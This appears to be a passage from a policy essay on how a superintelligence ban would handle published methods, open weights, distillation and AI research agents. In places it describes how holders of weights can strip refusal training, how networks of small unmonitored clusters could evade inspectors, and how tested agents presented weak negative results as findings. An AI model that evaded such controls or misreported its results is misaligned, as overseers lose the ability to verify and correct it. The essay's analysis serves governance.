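The leading companies already keep most of their best methods secret. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes how little they tell even the people who assess them. She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced models, and helped prepare its report on whether AI companies could lose control of their systems. The evaluators had to explain in advance how each question related to that risk, and could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact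 whatever they wanted.

A ban on publishing would change little for these companies. It would mainly affect universities and the companies that still publish their methods, whose papers outsiders can use. The estimates above do not separate progress from published methods and progress from secret ones. MIRI's lines run through the most efficient model at each level, so a company's secret technique counts as progress even if nobody else can copy it. An outsider with sixteen chips would have to rely on published methods and their own ideas, and would presumably advance more slowly than the table implies.

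Secrecy doesn't hold methods back for long, though. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and used less training computation. According to an Epoch AI essay, this is unsurprising if methods improve several-fold each year, especially if DeepSeek also relied heavily on distillation (training on another model's outputs). A rule on papers would not prevent distillation, and would do little to stop a rival from working out the same idea independently.

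The study by Gundlach and colleagues supports leaving papers unrestricted, but it also provides the strongest evidence for restricting them. If their analysis is right, most of the measured gain up to 2023 came from two ideas that anyone could read about: the transformer, published by Google researchers, and the Chinchilla rule, published by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Other people might have found both eventually, but even a delay of a few years would matter to a regulator who wants more time.

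To get that delay, the regulator would have had to recognise the importance of the two papers before publication. This would have been hard, because the transformer's advantage is modest in a small test and becomes enormous only in a large run. A reviewer under a ban could easily order small tests of a new method but would need an exemption for a large one, and so might approve the paper that mattered most. A narrow ban would require regulators to identify the most important methods in advance, a skill that AI researchers themselves lack. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues expect their research ban to be "somewhat broad within AI".

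A ban on this kind of research would apply directly to a fairly small group. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. But Scher admits that checking whether they have stopped looks hard, and calls this one of the plan's weak points. A ban on publication is much easier to enforce because publishing happens in public. However, it would not stop a secret project that never meant to publish, and would only give it fewer new papers to read.

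### Lowering the limit instead

A regulator who wanted to avoid censoring papers could lower the training limit as methods improve. Scher and colleagues say the coalition could change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. To hold capabilities steady, the coalition would have to divide the limits by r every year.

One objection is that the limit would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary computers. If r is 3, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from sixteen H100s to one in about two and a half years. If r is 10, it would take fourteen months. After that, the authorities would have to start monitoring consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor people's own computers, and they think it would be wrong even if it worked. Long before then, the rule would apply to many small laboratories and hospitals whose models nobody is worried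 about.

The regulator would also have to guess r. Suppose it divided the limit by 3 every year while methods improved by 10× a year. After three years, the most capable lawful run would be equivalent to one 37 times larger than the regulator intended. If it cut the limit too quickly, it would forbid harmless work. Annual cuts also couldn't keep up with another invention on the scale of the transformer, because anyone could start using it the day it was published, before Washington and Beijing could negotiate a new limit.

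These objections are much weaker for a short ban. If methods improve by 2× a year, as they might under a cap on scale, three years of progress would require cutting the limit eightfold, which would still let people run two H100s without monitoring. After five years the cut would be 32-fold and the allowance would be half an H100, so the authorities would be close to monitoring gaming computers. People who expect a ban to last a few years can therefore reasonably prefer lowering the limit over time to a rule on papers, but they couldn't rely on this if the ban had to last for decades, as Scher and colleagues think it may.

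### The case for publishing everything except the weights

Some people who want to slow AI down think secrecy is a large part of the problem. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published a proposal called Plan A. In *AI 2040*, the scenario that presents the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. The deal is a slowdown and not a ban, since companies in several countries continue to build stronger models under supervision.

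Plan A would make nearly all AI research public. The first proposal in the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* covers the algorithms, code and documentation of every leading project, but excludes the model weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive material. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo says companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can "check the AI company's homework". Cotra explains that anyone could see what a company's own researchers see and run the same experiments, but nobody, including those researchers, could look at the weights directly.

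Cotra thinks this would make AI much easier to govern. Outside scientists could follow up on things nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers at rival companies, who have the most relevant expertise and a strong incentive to complain, could point out violations as they happened. A company would also find it much harder to train a hidden loyalty to itself into a system that a government later relies on. She doubts it will happen, because companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

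MIRI's draft could forbid people to share almost everything that Plan A would publish. Plan A is designed to slow the improvement of methods by having most progress come from larger supervised training runs, but it includes no attempt to stop algorithms from spreading. One commenter on *AI 2040* objected that researchers who communicate freely might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that limits on giant computing clusters would no longer keep people safe.

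The scenario includes such a case in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from small amounts of data after its release. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice at once, and a frantic debate follows. The method could be worth a fortune, but it would also undermine pre-release safety checks that assume the model will stay much the same. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, complains that the plan has no procedure for deciding whether governments should prohibit such a method. With transparency, everyone learns about the problem and how the method works before anyone has the authority to act.

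Much of the disagreement with MIRI comes from the different situations the two proposals assume. Under Plan A, companies lawfully train more powerful models each year, so the public has an obvious interest in knowing how they train them. MIRI's ban would outlaw that training, so the public would have less to check, and a better training recipe would mainly help someone who intends to break the rules or to get as much as possible out of a small run. Kokotajlo's argument for openness is therefore much weaker when applied to a ban.

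A regulator has to know how good a model somebody could train with 10²² FLOP, and public papers are an easy and fairly reliable way to find out. If nobody published, the regulator would have to depend on informants and intelligence agencies, and might not notice that its limit had stopped working. MIRI's drafters partly address this by having inspectors treat an unfamiliar method in a monitored run as evidence of forbidden research. That would not help with runs too small to be monitored, which are the ones that better methods make dangerous.

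### Would it be enough to tell inspectors?

A company could disclose its methods only to inspectors. MIRI's draft already requires this for monitored training runs. Inspectors could check that a laboratory was obeying the rules and track how fast methods were improving, without making the methods public. This looks better for a ban than either publishing all methods or keeping them entirely secret.

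An official inspectorate would still lose some of the benefits Cotra sees in full transparency. While METR was working on its risk report, only a small group inside the organisation could see and discuss all the information for several months. Once the redactions were settled and the group could talk to more people, they heard points they had not thought of. An inspectorate would probably have the same trouble, and would be under more pressure to keep quiet. Cotra thinks outside auditing is the most likely substitute for full transparency and is optimistic about placing assessors inside companies, but she thinks anything less than full openness would make it harder to know whether to trust the systems.

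Inspections would also create a diplomatic problem, because Chinese inspectors would learn American AI methods and American inspectors Chinese ones. The two governments most able to build a superintelligence would be the first to see each other's secrets. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of verification. A jointly run body could limit leaks by letting inspectors examine code on a company's premises without taking copies, but inspectors could still remember useful ideas.

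Some findings could stay public even if only inspectors saw the methods behind them. METR asked companies whether their models could reason in an internal code that people can't read, instead of in English. Every participating company said its models were not built that way. These answers gave the public important information about safety without revealing methods that rival developers could copy.

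### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some safety research also makes models more useful. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI to make models less harmful, by training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of written principles. Gundlach and colleagues mention it among methods that make a model more useful without making its pre-training more efficient. Safety researchers also did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Developers then used it to turn text predictors into products that millions of people wanted.

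An exemption for "safety research" would let both of these papers through, along with any other paper labelled that way. A test based on the computation saved would also let them through, since neither reduces the compute needed for pre-training. A rule based on a paper's overall effect on what models can do would restrict both, but also much of the work that aims to make AI controllable. That effect is also hard to judge at publication, because a method may do little for the models of its day. Epoch AI's essayist thinks that human feedback would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, though it became very important for models on the scale of GPT-4.

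MIRI has particular reason to care about papers that advance both safety and capability. One condition that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt is a strong field of alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) with years of success behind it. Researchers who cannot read one another's results will take longer to build such a field, so the ban will have to last longer. Methods would continue to improve in secret during those extra years, though perhaps more slowly. Circulating these papers among vetted safety researchers would do less damage than banning them completely or publishing them openly, provided that the vetting admits people outside the few companies and governments that already know the most.

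## What does releasing a model's weights give to others?

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights gets the result of its training run without having to repeat it. The run may have taken months, but copying the weights takes minutes or hours. Someone who has only a published method still has to do a training run, though the method makes it cheaper.

Weights in effect store the computation used to train a model. A recipient gets the results of that computation without repeating it, but can't reuse the computation to train a different model. A training limit restricts only computation performed after the ban begins, so it doesn't cover the computation already stored in existing weights.

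Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have to pay for the final training run or for the experiments and failed attempts that came before it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their computation for experiments, such as testing whether a new algorithm still works at larger scale. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

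### What a holder can do

The simplest use of the weights is to run the model. The holder needs no account, and no provider sees the requests. Running a strong model takes good hardware, but the hardware needed for a given level of performance falls quickly. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the leading models within a year.

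Running these models can also be cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compares prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). One long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which customers can use only as a service. At advertised prices, it would have cost about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both of which anyone can download.

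Someone who has a model's weights can also continue training it. Z.ai did this with its own model in August 2026. According to the company, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

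GLM-5.2 was already public, so an outsider could have started from nearly the same place as Z.ai. But the outsider would have lacked Z.ai's staff, training data and chips. It is also unclear whether the same gains are possible under the cap of 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's draft sets for post-training.

Downloaded weights can also be used for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). DeepSeek used answers from its open-weight reasoning model R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which were also public. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Epoch AI reports that the student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%, so a very small student lacks much of the teacher's ability. Someone who has the teacher's weights can generate as many answers as their hardware allows without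 anyone else noticing.

The holder can also study the model's design. A usable release must include the network's structure, because software needs it to run the weights, but the developer can still keep the training data and recipe secret. Of the things a release gives others, the design probably adds least, because rivals can often work it out from much less information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

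### Sixteen chips and a download

MIRI's draft agreement offers a way to put numbers on the difference a download makes. The largest cluster it leaves unmonitored has the computing power of sixteen H100 chips, and each H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. No training run keeps chips fully busy. If these achieve 40% of their maximum speed, then in a year they perform

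16 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train gpt-oss-120B. The owner of the sixteen chips would need 25 years to repeat that run. If the owner downloaded the model instead, they could complete a post-training run at the draft's cap of 10²³ FLOP in about six months.

The calculation assumes that the chips run without interruption and that the owner has suitable data and knows how to use it. It also uses more cautious assumptions than MIRI's own calculation, in which both runs are 2.5 times faster. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of the chips, and that the chips run at 50% of their maximum speed, a combination they call "realistic but optimistic". Under those assumptions, the training run takes ten years and the post-training run takes 73 days, the shorter times mentioned earlier.

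Distillation can take far less. Epoch AI notes that a developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight and each token, so a student with 32 billion weights needs

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The sixteen chips could do this in a day and a half, not counting the time to generate the teacher's answers. The run is less than a tenth of the size at which MIRI's draft starts to require permission.

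The table repeats the 25-year calculation for other models, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training computation. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training FLOP | Time on sixteen H100s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | Public | 8.1 × 10²³ | 4 years | 113 |
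| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Public | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 17 years | 133 |
| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | Public | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 25 years | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Public | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 21 years | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Public | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 29 years | 148 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Private | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 105 years | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Private | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 330 years | 150 |

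This example shows that a training limit is much less of an obstacle to someone who starts from a download than to someone who starts from nothing, but not that six months of post-training would produce anything near a superintelligence. The post-training would add about 2% to the computation used to train gpt-oss-120B, which scored 17 points below GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model in the spring of 2026. Large companies post-train much stronger models with far more hardware and have not produced a superintelligence that way.

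### How far open models trail the private ones

How much a new release gives others depends on what private models can do that open-weight ones cannot. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading private ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for chance, they repeatedly resampled the test results and treated the open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5% of the samples.

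That test is generous, and the lag rose to six months when the researchers required the open model to have the higher score. The gap in scores also suggests that four months is too low. It averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), and Epoch AI finds elsewhere that the leading score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months and a gain of 11 takes more than nine.

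Epoch AI gives two further reasons why the true gap may be larger. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests, and leading companies don't always release their best models. The tuning may be a serious problem, since the essay *How far behind are open models* compares results from public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

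For cyberattacks, AISI put the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically trained novice to expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second was an attack on a simulated network. The main example had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

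The headline figure slightly overstates how well DeepSeek's model did. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from a smaller set of tests. They also do not show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not carry out a long plan. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models in both kinds of test, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

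AISI estimates that the gap was six to ten months in 2025 and has since narrowed. But its comparison only includes private models released by February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI has observed, and AISI does not claim that open models will match them as quickly. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest private American models.

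Newer estimates are at the upper end of AISI's range. In October 2026, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own index of cyber abilities, although the model had beaten leading American models on CyberGym two months earlier. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Most of this evidence fits a lag of half a year or somewhat more.

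Open models are now useful despite such a lag. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that have earned Anthropic its revenue.

### Why the lag would matter more under a ban

At present, the best private models and the open models behind them are both improving. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best private models keep learning to do more valuable things. AISI regards the lag as time for people who defend computer networks to prepare. They get a new period to prepare whenever the private models improve.

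If a ban stopped the leading developers, they would lose their half-year lead in about that time to anyone who could still train models. Scher and colleagues apply this reasoning to countries. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Nothing would then prevent these developers from going further.

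If the ban covered everyone, the followers could no longer train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP either, so they would have to get closer to the old leaders through better methods, post-training and distillation. Training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 times that limit. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of 3 each year, a developer who obeyed the ban could train an equally good model from scratch after about 19 months, or after nine months if it fell by a factor of 10. Models that needed much larger runs would stay out of reach for longer.

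This changes how much harm a release can do. People who assess releases often consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Without a ban, a company that publishes its best model gives others something they would probably have had half a year later. Under a ban that works, they might otherwise have waited for years. The same release therefore adds more risk under a ban, and the better the ban works, the more risk it adds. A ban would also greatly weaken the argument that somebody else will soon publish an equally good model, which is a reasonable defence of open release today, because nobody would be allowed to train one.

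Downloading a model's weights can only bring people up to the level the leading developers have reached. If no existing model is a superintelligence, publishing all of them would not create one. The danger would come from what some recipients did afterwards, and there would be many more recipients than there are companies with leading models now.

### Why a release is permanent

A company that offers a model as a service can look for misuse, fix flaws in its safeguards, close a customer's account or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses all of these options by publishing the weights, and the Centre for Future Generations likewise says that open-weight models have "no undo button". Anyone can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

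A company therefore cannot reverse a wrong decision to publish a model, but it can reverse a wrong decision to withhold one by publishing it later. Until then, the public loses benefits such as privacy and independent research.

Waiting a few months helps only if the company learns what it needs to know in that time. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, who used it in controlled environments. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company was delaying the release of the weights while it finished its safety work. By mid-October, Epoch AI listed GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. Two weeks later, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A provider could respond to such a finding by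 restricting its service, but once the weights are public, defenders can only try to deliver their updates faster.

Permanence is a greater problem for a ban meant to last for decades, because whoever approves a release has to judge it by the methods available at the time. If post-training improved by a factor of 3 each year, the rate that one study found for pre-training, then after about two years a post-training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission under MIRI's draft, would achieve as much as a run of 10²³ FLOP does at the start. Post-training may well improve at a different rate. Whatever the rate, a regulator who noticed the improvement could lower the limits on new runs but could not weaken a model that had already been published.

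### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers could release weights with less worry if they could build in safeguards that recipients could not remove, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly discouraging. The most common safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI concludes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. In AISI's own tests of open models, safeguards barely hindered the testers. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers still completed their evaluation.

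Monitoring and filters work better when the provider controls the machines, but someone who receives the weights has no obligation to use either. Safeguards can also fail by accident. The Centre for Future Generations describes research in which users unintentionally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for another purpose. Standard tests often failed to detect the change, so the users might not have known.

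AISI thinks that combining several measures could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety. One idea is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since it should be harder to teach a model something it never learned than to undo its training to refuse. This might work fairly well for a specialised subject such as virus engineering. It is much less promising for a ban on superintelligence, because the abilities that would help someone build a stronger AI are general, such as reasoning and programming, and a developer who removed them would have little left to release.

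Even a safeguard that worked perfectly against hacking or biological weapons would not settle whether a ban should cover weights, because someone can continue training a downloaded model without asking it for anything it would refuse.

### Learning from a model through a paid service

Developers can distil a model without access to its weights by training on its answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as a developer needs to distil R1. Training a model with 32 billion weights on that much text would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP. MIRI's draft would require permission for this training, although it would use only a fifth of the cap on post-training.

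It is hard to tell how much computation distillation saves. The Qwen2.5 students reached their math scores with several orders of magnitude less pre-training than they would otherwise have needed, but the saving on a test of scientific knowledge was only several-fold. The essay's tentative estimate for a wider range of abilities is a several-fold saving, probably less than ten-fold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that did better than others of its size with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was one of several techniques its developers used, so it explains at most part of that gain.

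Distillation also has limits that downloading the weights doesn't. The author would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Distilled models may be tuned to particular tests and do worse elsewhere, and they tend to recall facts poorly. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings will probably still need large-scale training by trial and error.

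A company that distils Claude also needs a reasonably strong model of its own to use as the student, and that model may have taken 10²⁴ FLOP or more to train. Everyone else has to start from a published model. Open weights and paid services therefore reinforce each other, because a small group can download the product of years of computation it could never perform itself, then use a paid service to add some of what the best private models have learned since.

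A provider can make this harder by limiting the number of requests, watching for customers who seem to be collecting training data, and offering its strongest models only to people it trusts. These measures are imperfect, since MiniMax apparently got its 100 billion tokens from a company that objects to the practice. But the provider can tighten them at any time, and it can stop a customer from getting more answers by closing the account.

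A ban that restricted the publication of weights but ignored services that let people query models would therefore slow the spread of abilities without stopping it. This continued spread would matter more once the leading models stopped improving. A model trained on the answers of a leading model is always somewhat out of date while leading models keep improving, but under a ban its developer could collect answers from the same model for years.

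### Would monitoring the chips be enough?

Supporters of a training-only ban can accept most of this and still see no need for a rule about weights. Anyone who wants to make a downloaded model much more dangerous has to train it, and training needs chips. MIRI's draft would put inspectors in every facility with more than sixteen H100s to look for forbidden post-training as well as pre-training. On this view, a downloaded model does no harm until somebody misuses it, and the inspectors would catch the misuse.

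For large runs in member countries, this is probably right. A company spending 10²⁵ FLOP on an old open model would need hundreds of chips for about a year, even at the optimistic speeds MIRI assumes, and inspectors would likely notice. Large runs are also the most likely to produce something far beyond today's models. This is a strong argument against treating every release as an emergency.

The protection is much weaker for small clusters. MIRI chose sixteen H100s partly because training from scratch on them would take two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues consider somewhat impractical. But the cap on post-training is ten times lower, and the same chips could reach it in 73 days. An owner who went past the cap would break the agreement, but no inspector would be monitoring the cluster.

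To make an illegal post-training run take two years as well, the coalition would have to reduce the limit on unmonitored clusters from sixteen H100s to fewer than two. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible lower limit, but that would only double the 73 days. They expect inspectors to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult to find. The limit of sixteen is already a compromise between slowing illegal training and what inspectors can detect.

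Monitoring also does little about people who only run a model. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could allow only slow connections and leave people free to run what they like. This is safe only while the models are not dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues thought that was still true in August 2025, but they warn that governments would need more invasive controls on use if it changed. Where the weights are public, those controls would have to reach every machine able to run the model.

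Some chips are also in countries that might not join. The draft would stop its members from selling those countries more chips, and the chips they already have would lose value as they aged. But a country outside the agreement with a few thousand chips could do much more with a leading private model than with the best one it could train itself, and inspectors could not visit it.

So the objection holds for models that are already public or no better than those, because a rule against sharing them would restrict people without denying anything to a group that wanted to break the ban. The objection is much less convincing for the strongest models that companies have so far kept private. Keeping those models private would involve only a few companies, whereas relying on chip monitoring after their release would require inspectors to find every owner of two H100s.

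## Do coding and research agents speed AI development enough to be covered?

Some AI agents can now do part of an AI researcher's job. This casts doubt on the case for a ban that covers only training runs, which depends on running an existing model being fairly harmless. If agents keep finding better training methods, a fixed limit on training will allow increasingly capable models.

### Models, agent software and training software

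The most important tool is a model that can write code and run experiments. It can edit a training program, start a small run, read the result and try something else. A model that is very good at programming already has much of this ability, so developers don't need to build one specially for AI research. It would therefore be hard to restrict AI research agents by law without also restricting advanced coding models.

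Agent software, or scaffolding, keeps a model working on a long task. Both people and agents can improve it without training a model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects of this kind. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system keeps the versions that score well on programming tests. AIDE2 improves the tools and instructions that an automated experimenter uses. Neither project has to change a model's weights, so a limit on training runs would not apply.

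Training software includes the libraries that divide a run among many chips. Most of it is routine, and a ban would gain little by restricting it. Libraries for training across scattered sites are more worrying. If they worked well over slow connections, they would weaken two parts of MIRI's draft agreement: the exemption for clusters of up to sixteen H100s, and the use of slow connections to let a data centre run models but not train them.

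One such cluster would need two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP, but fifty working together would need about 15 days, or two months if slow connections wasted three-quarters of their capacity. The chips for all fifty would cost about $25 million at 2025 prices, which is too much for a hobbyist but not for a company or a government. The owners would be breaking the agreement, since the draft treats chips networked to work together as one cluster, but no inspector would be watching any of the fifty sites.

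### Progress without a forbidden run

Scher and colleagues accept that a ban controlling only training would not be enough if somebody had already trained an AI that could substantially automate AI development. They write that governments would then also have to control how people run models, because such an AI could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware. The draft is meant to stop progress before that point, and in August 2025 they judged that existing models had not obviously reached it.

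An agent still has to test its ideas for better training methods, and each test is a training run. But the tests can be small. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents beat human experts at optimising models on the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Runs that small need no permission under MIRI's draft, so an agent could lawfully do thousands of them. It would need chips, though, and it could easily miss a method whose advantage appears only in a large run.

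Other improvements need no training. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making models cheaper to run and getting better performance out of finished models. They expect less help with new network designs, which take many resources to check. If they are right, agents will be most useful for the improvements that a training limit doesn't restrict.

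### How much AI research do agents already do?

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. The index runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that Claude "leads" a piece of work, at AL4, if it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its work at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, which means Claude at least did large parts of the work under close direction, but none was at AL5.

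According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't easily check the figures, but Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its staff.

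Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the work goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, the whole would go only 1.35 times faster, because the other 74% would take as long as before. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code.

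Most estimates of the speed-up come from surveys. According to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent thought Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, multiplied their output by about four. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a METR survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

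METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the report's survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging their own gains from AI. But METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

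Some other evidence doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity. Anthropic compared the next steps that its models and its researchers chose in real research sessions. The best model's choice was better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company short of chips would be unlikely to do that if it thought the agents were useless, although its managers could be wrong about how much the agents help.

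### What happened when agents had to answer a research question

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and further credit for experiments. It also had web access, but could not look up the answer because nobody had published it. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

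The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the money they had for running the model. The papers failed dozens of rounds of automated review, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

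Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. But both companies have since released stronger models.

These results are less reassuring for a ban than they look. The agents failed at choosing what to study and at recognising when an approach was hopeless. Someone trying to get a stronger model out of a small lawful run can often avoid these problems, because the goal is already set and measurable, namely to reach the same performance with less computation. Agents already do well on tasks of this kind. The study does suggest that they would struggle to invent something as important as the transformer, and an invention of that size would threaten a training limit far more than a series of small savings.

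Researchers who have reviewed the evidence are reluctant to draw firm conclusions. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data, mainly from tests of what AI systems can do, may not reflect how much automation happens in practice. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the public depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

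Still, MIRI's judgement of August 2025 is hard to defend for the strongest private models of late 2026. Agents do a large part of the work at one leading laboratory, and the share they lead rose from almost nothing in six months. Nobody has shown that they make research several times faster or could continue it without people. But Scher and colleagues said governments would need controls on use once AI could merely "substantially automate" AI development, and a negotiator drafting a ban now could not safely assume that AI can't do that.

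### Would progress feed on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training computation. They wrote about the economics of AI and not about bans, but a training limit would create much the same situation by holding training computation fixed. In their model, better methods produce a more capable AI, which helps researchers find still better methods. Progress accelerates by itself if

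a × b × c > 1.

Here *a* is how fast methods improve relative to the growth in research effort. They set it to 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. Next, *c* is how strongly capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, responds to better methods. They estimate it at 6.5. Finally, *b* is how much one extra point on the index adds to research effort. For the product to exceed 1, *b* must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

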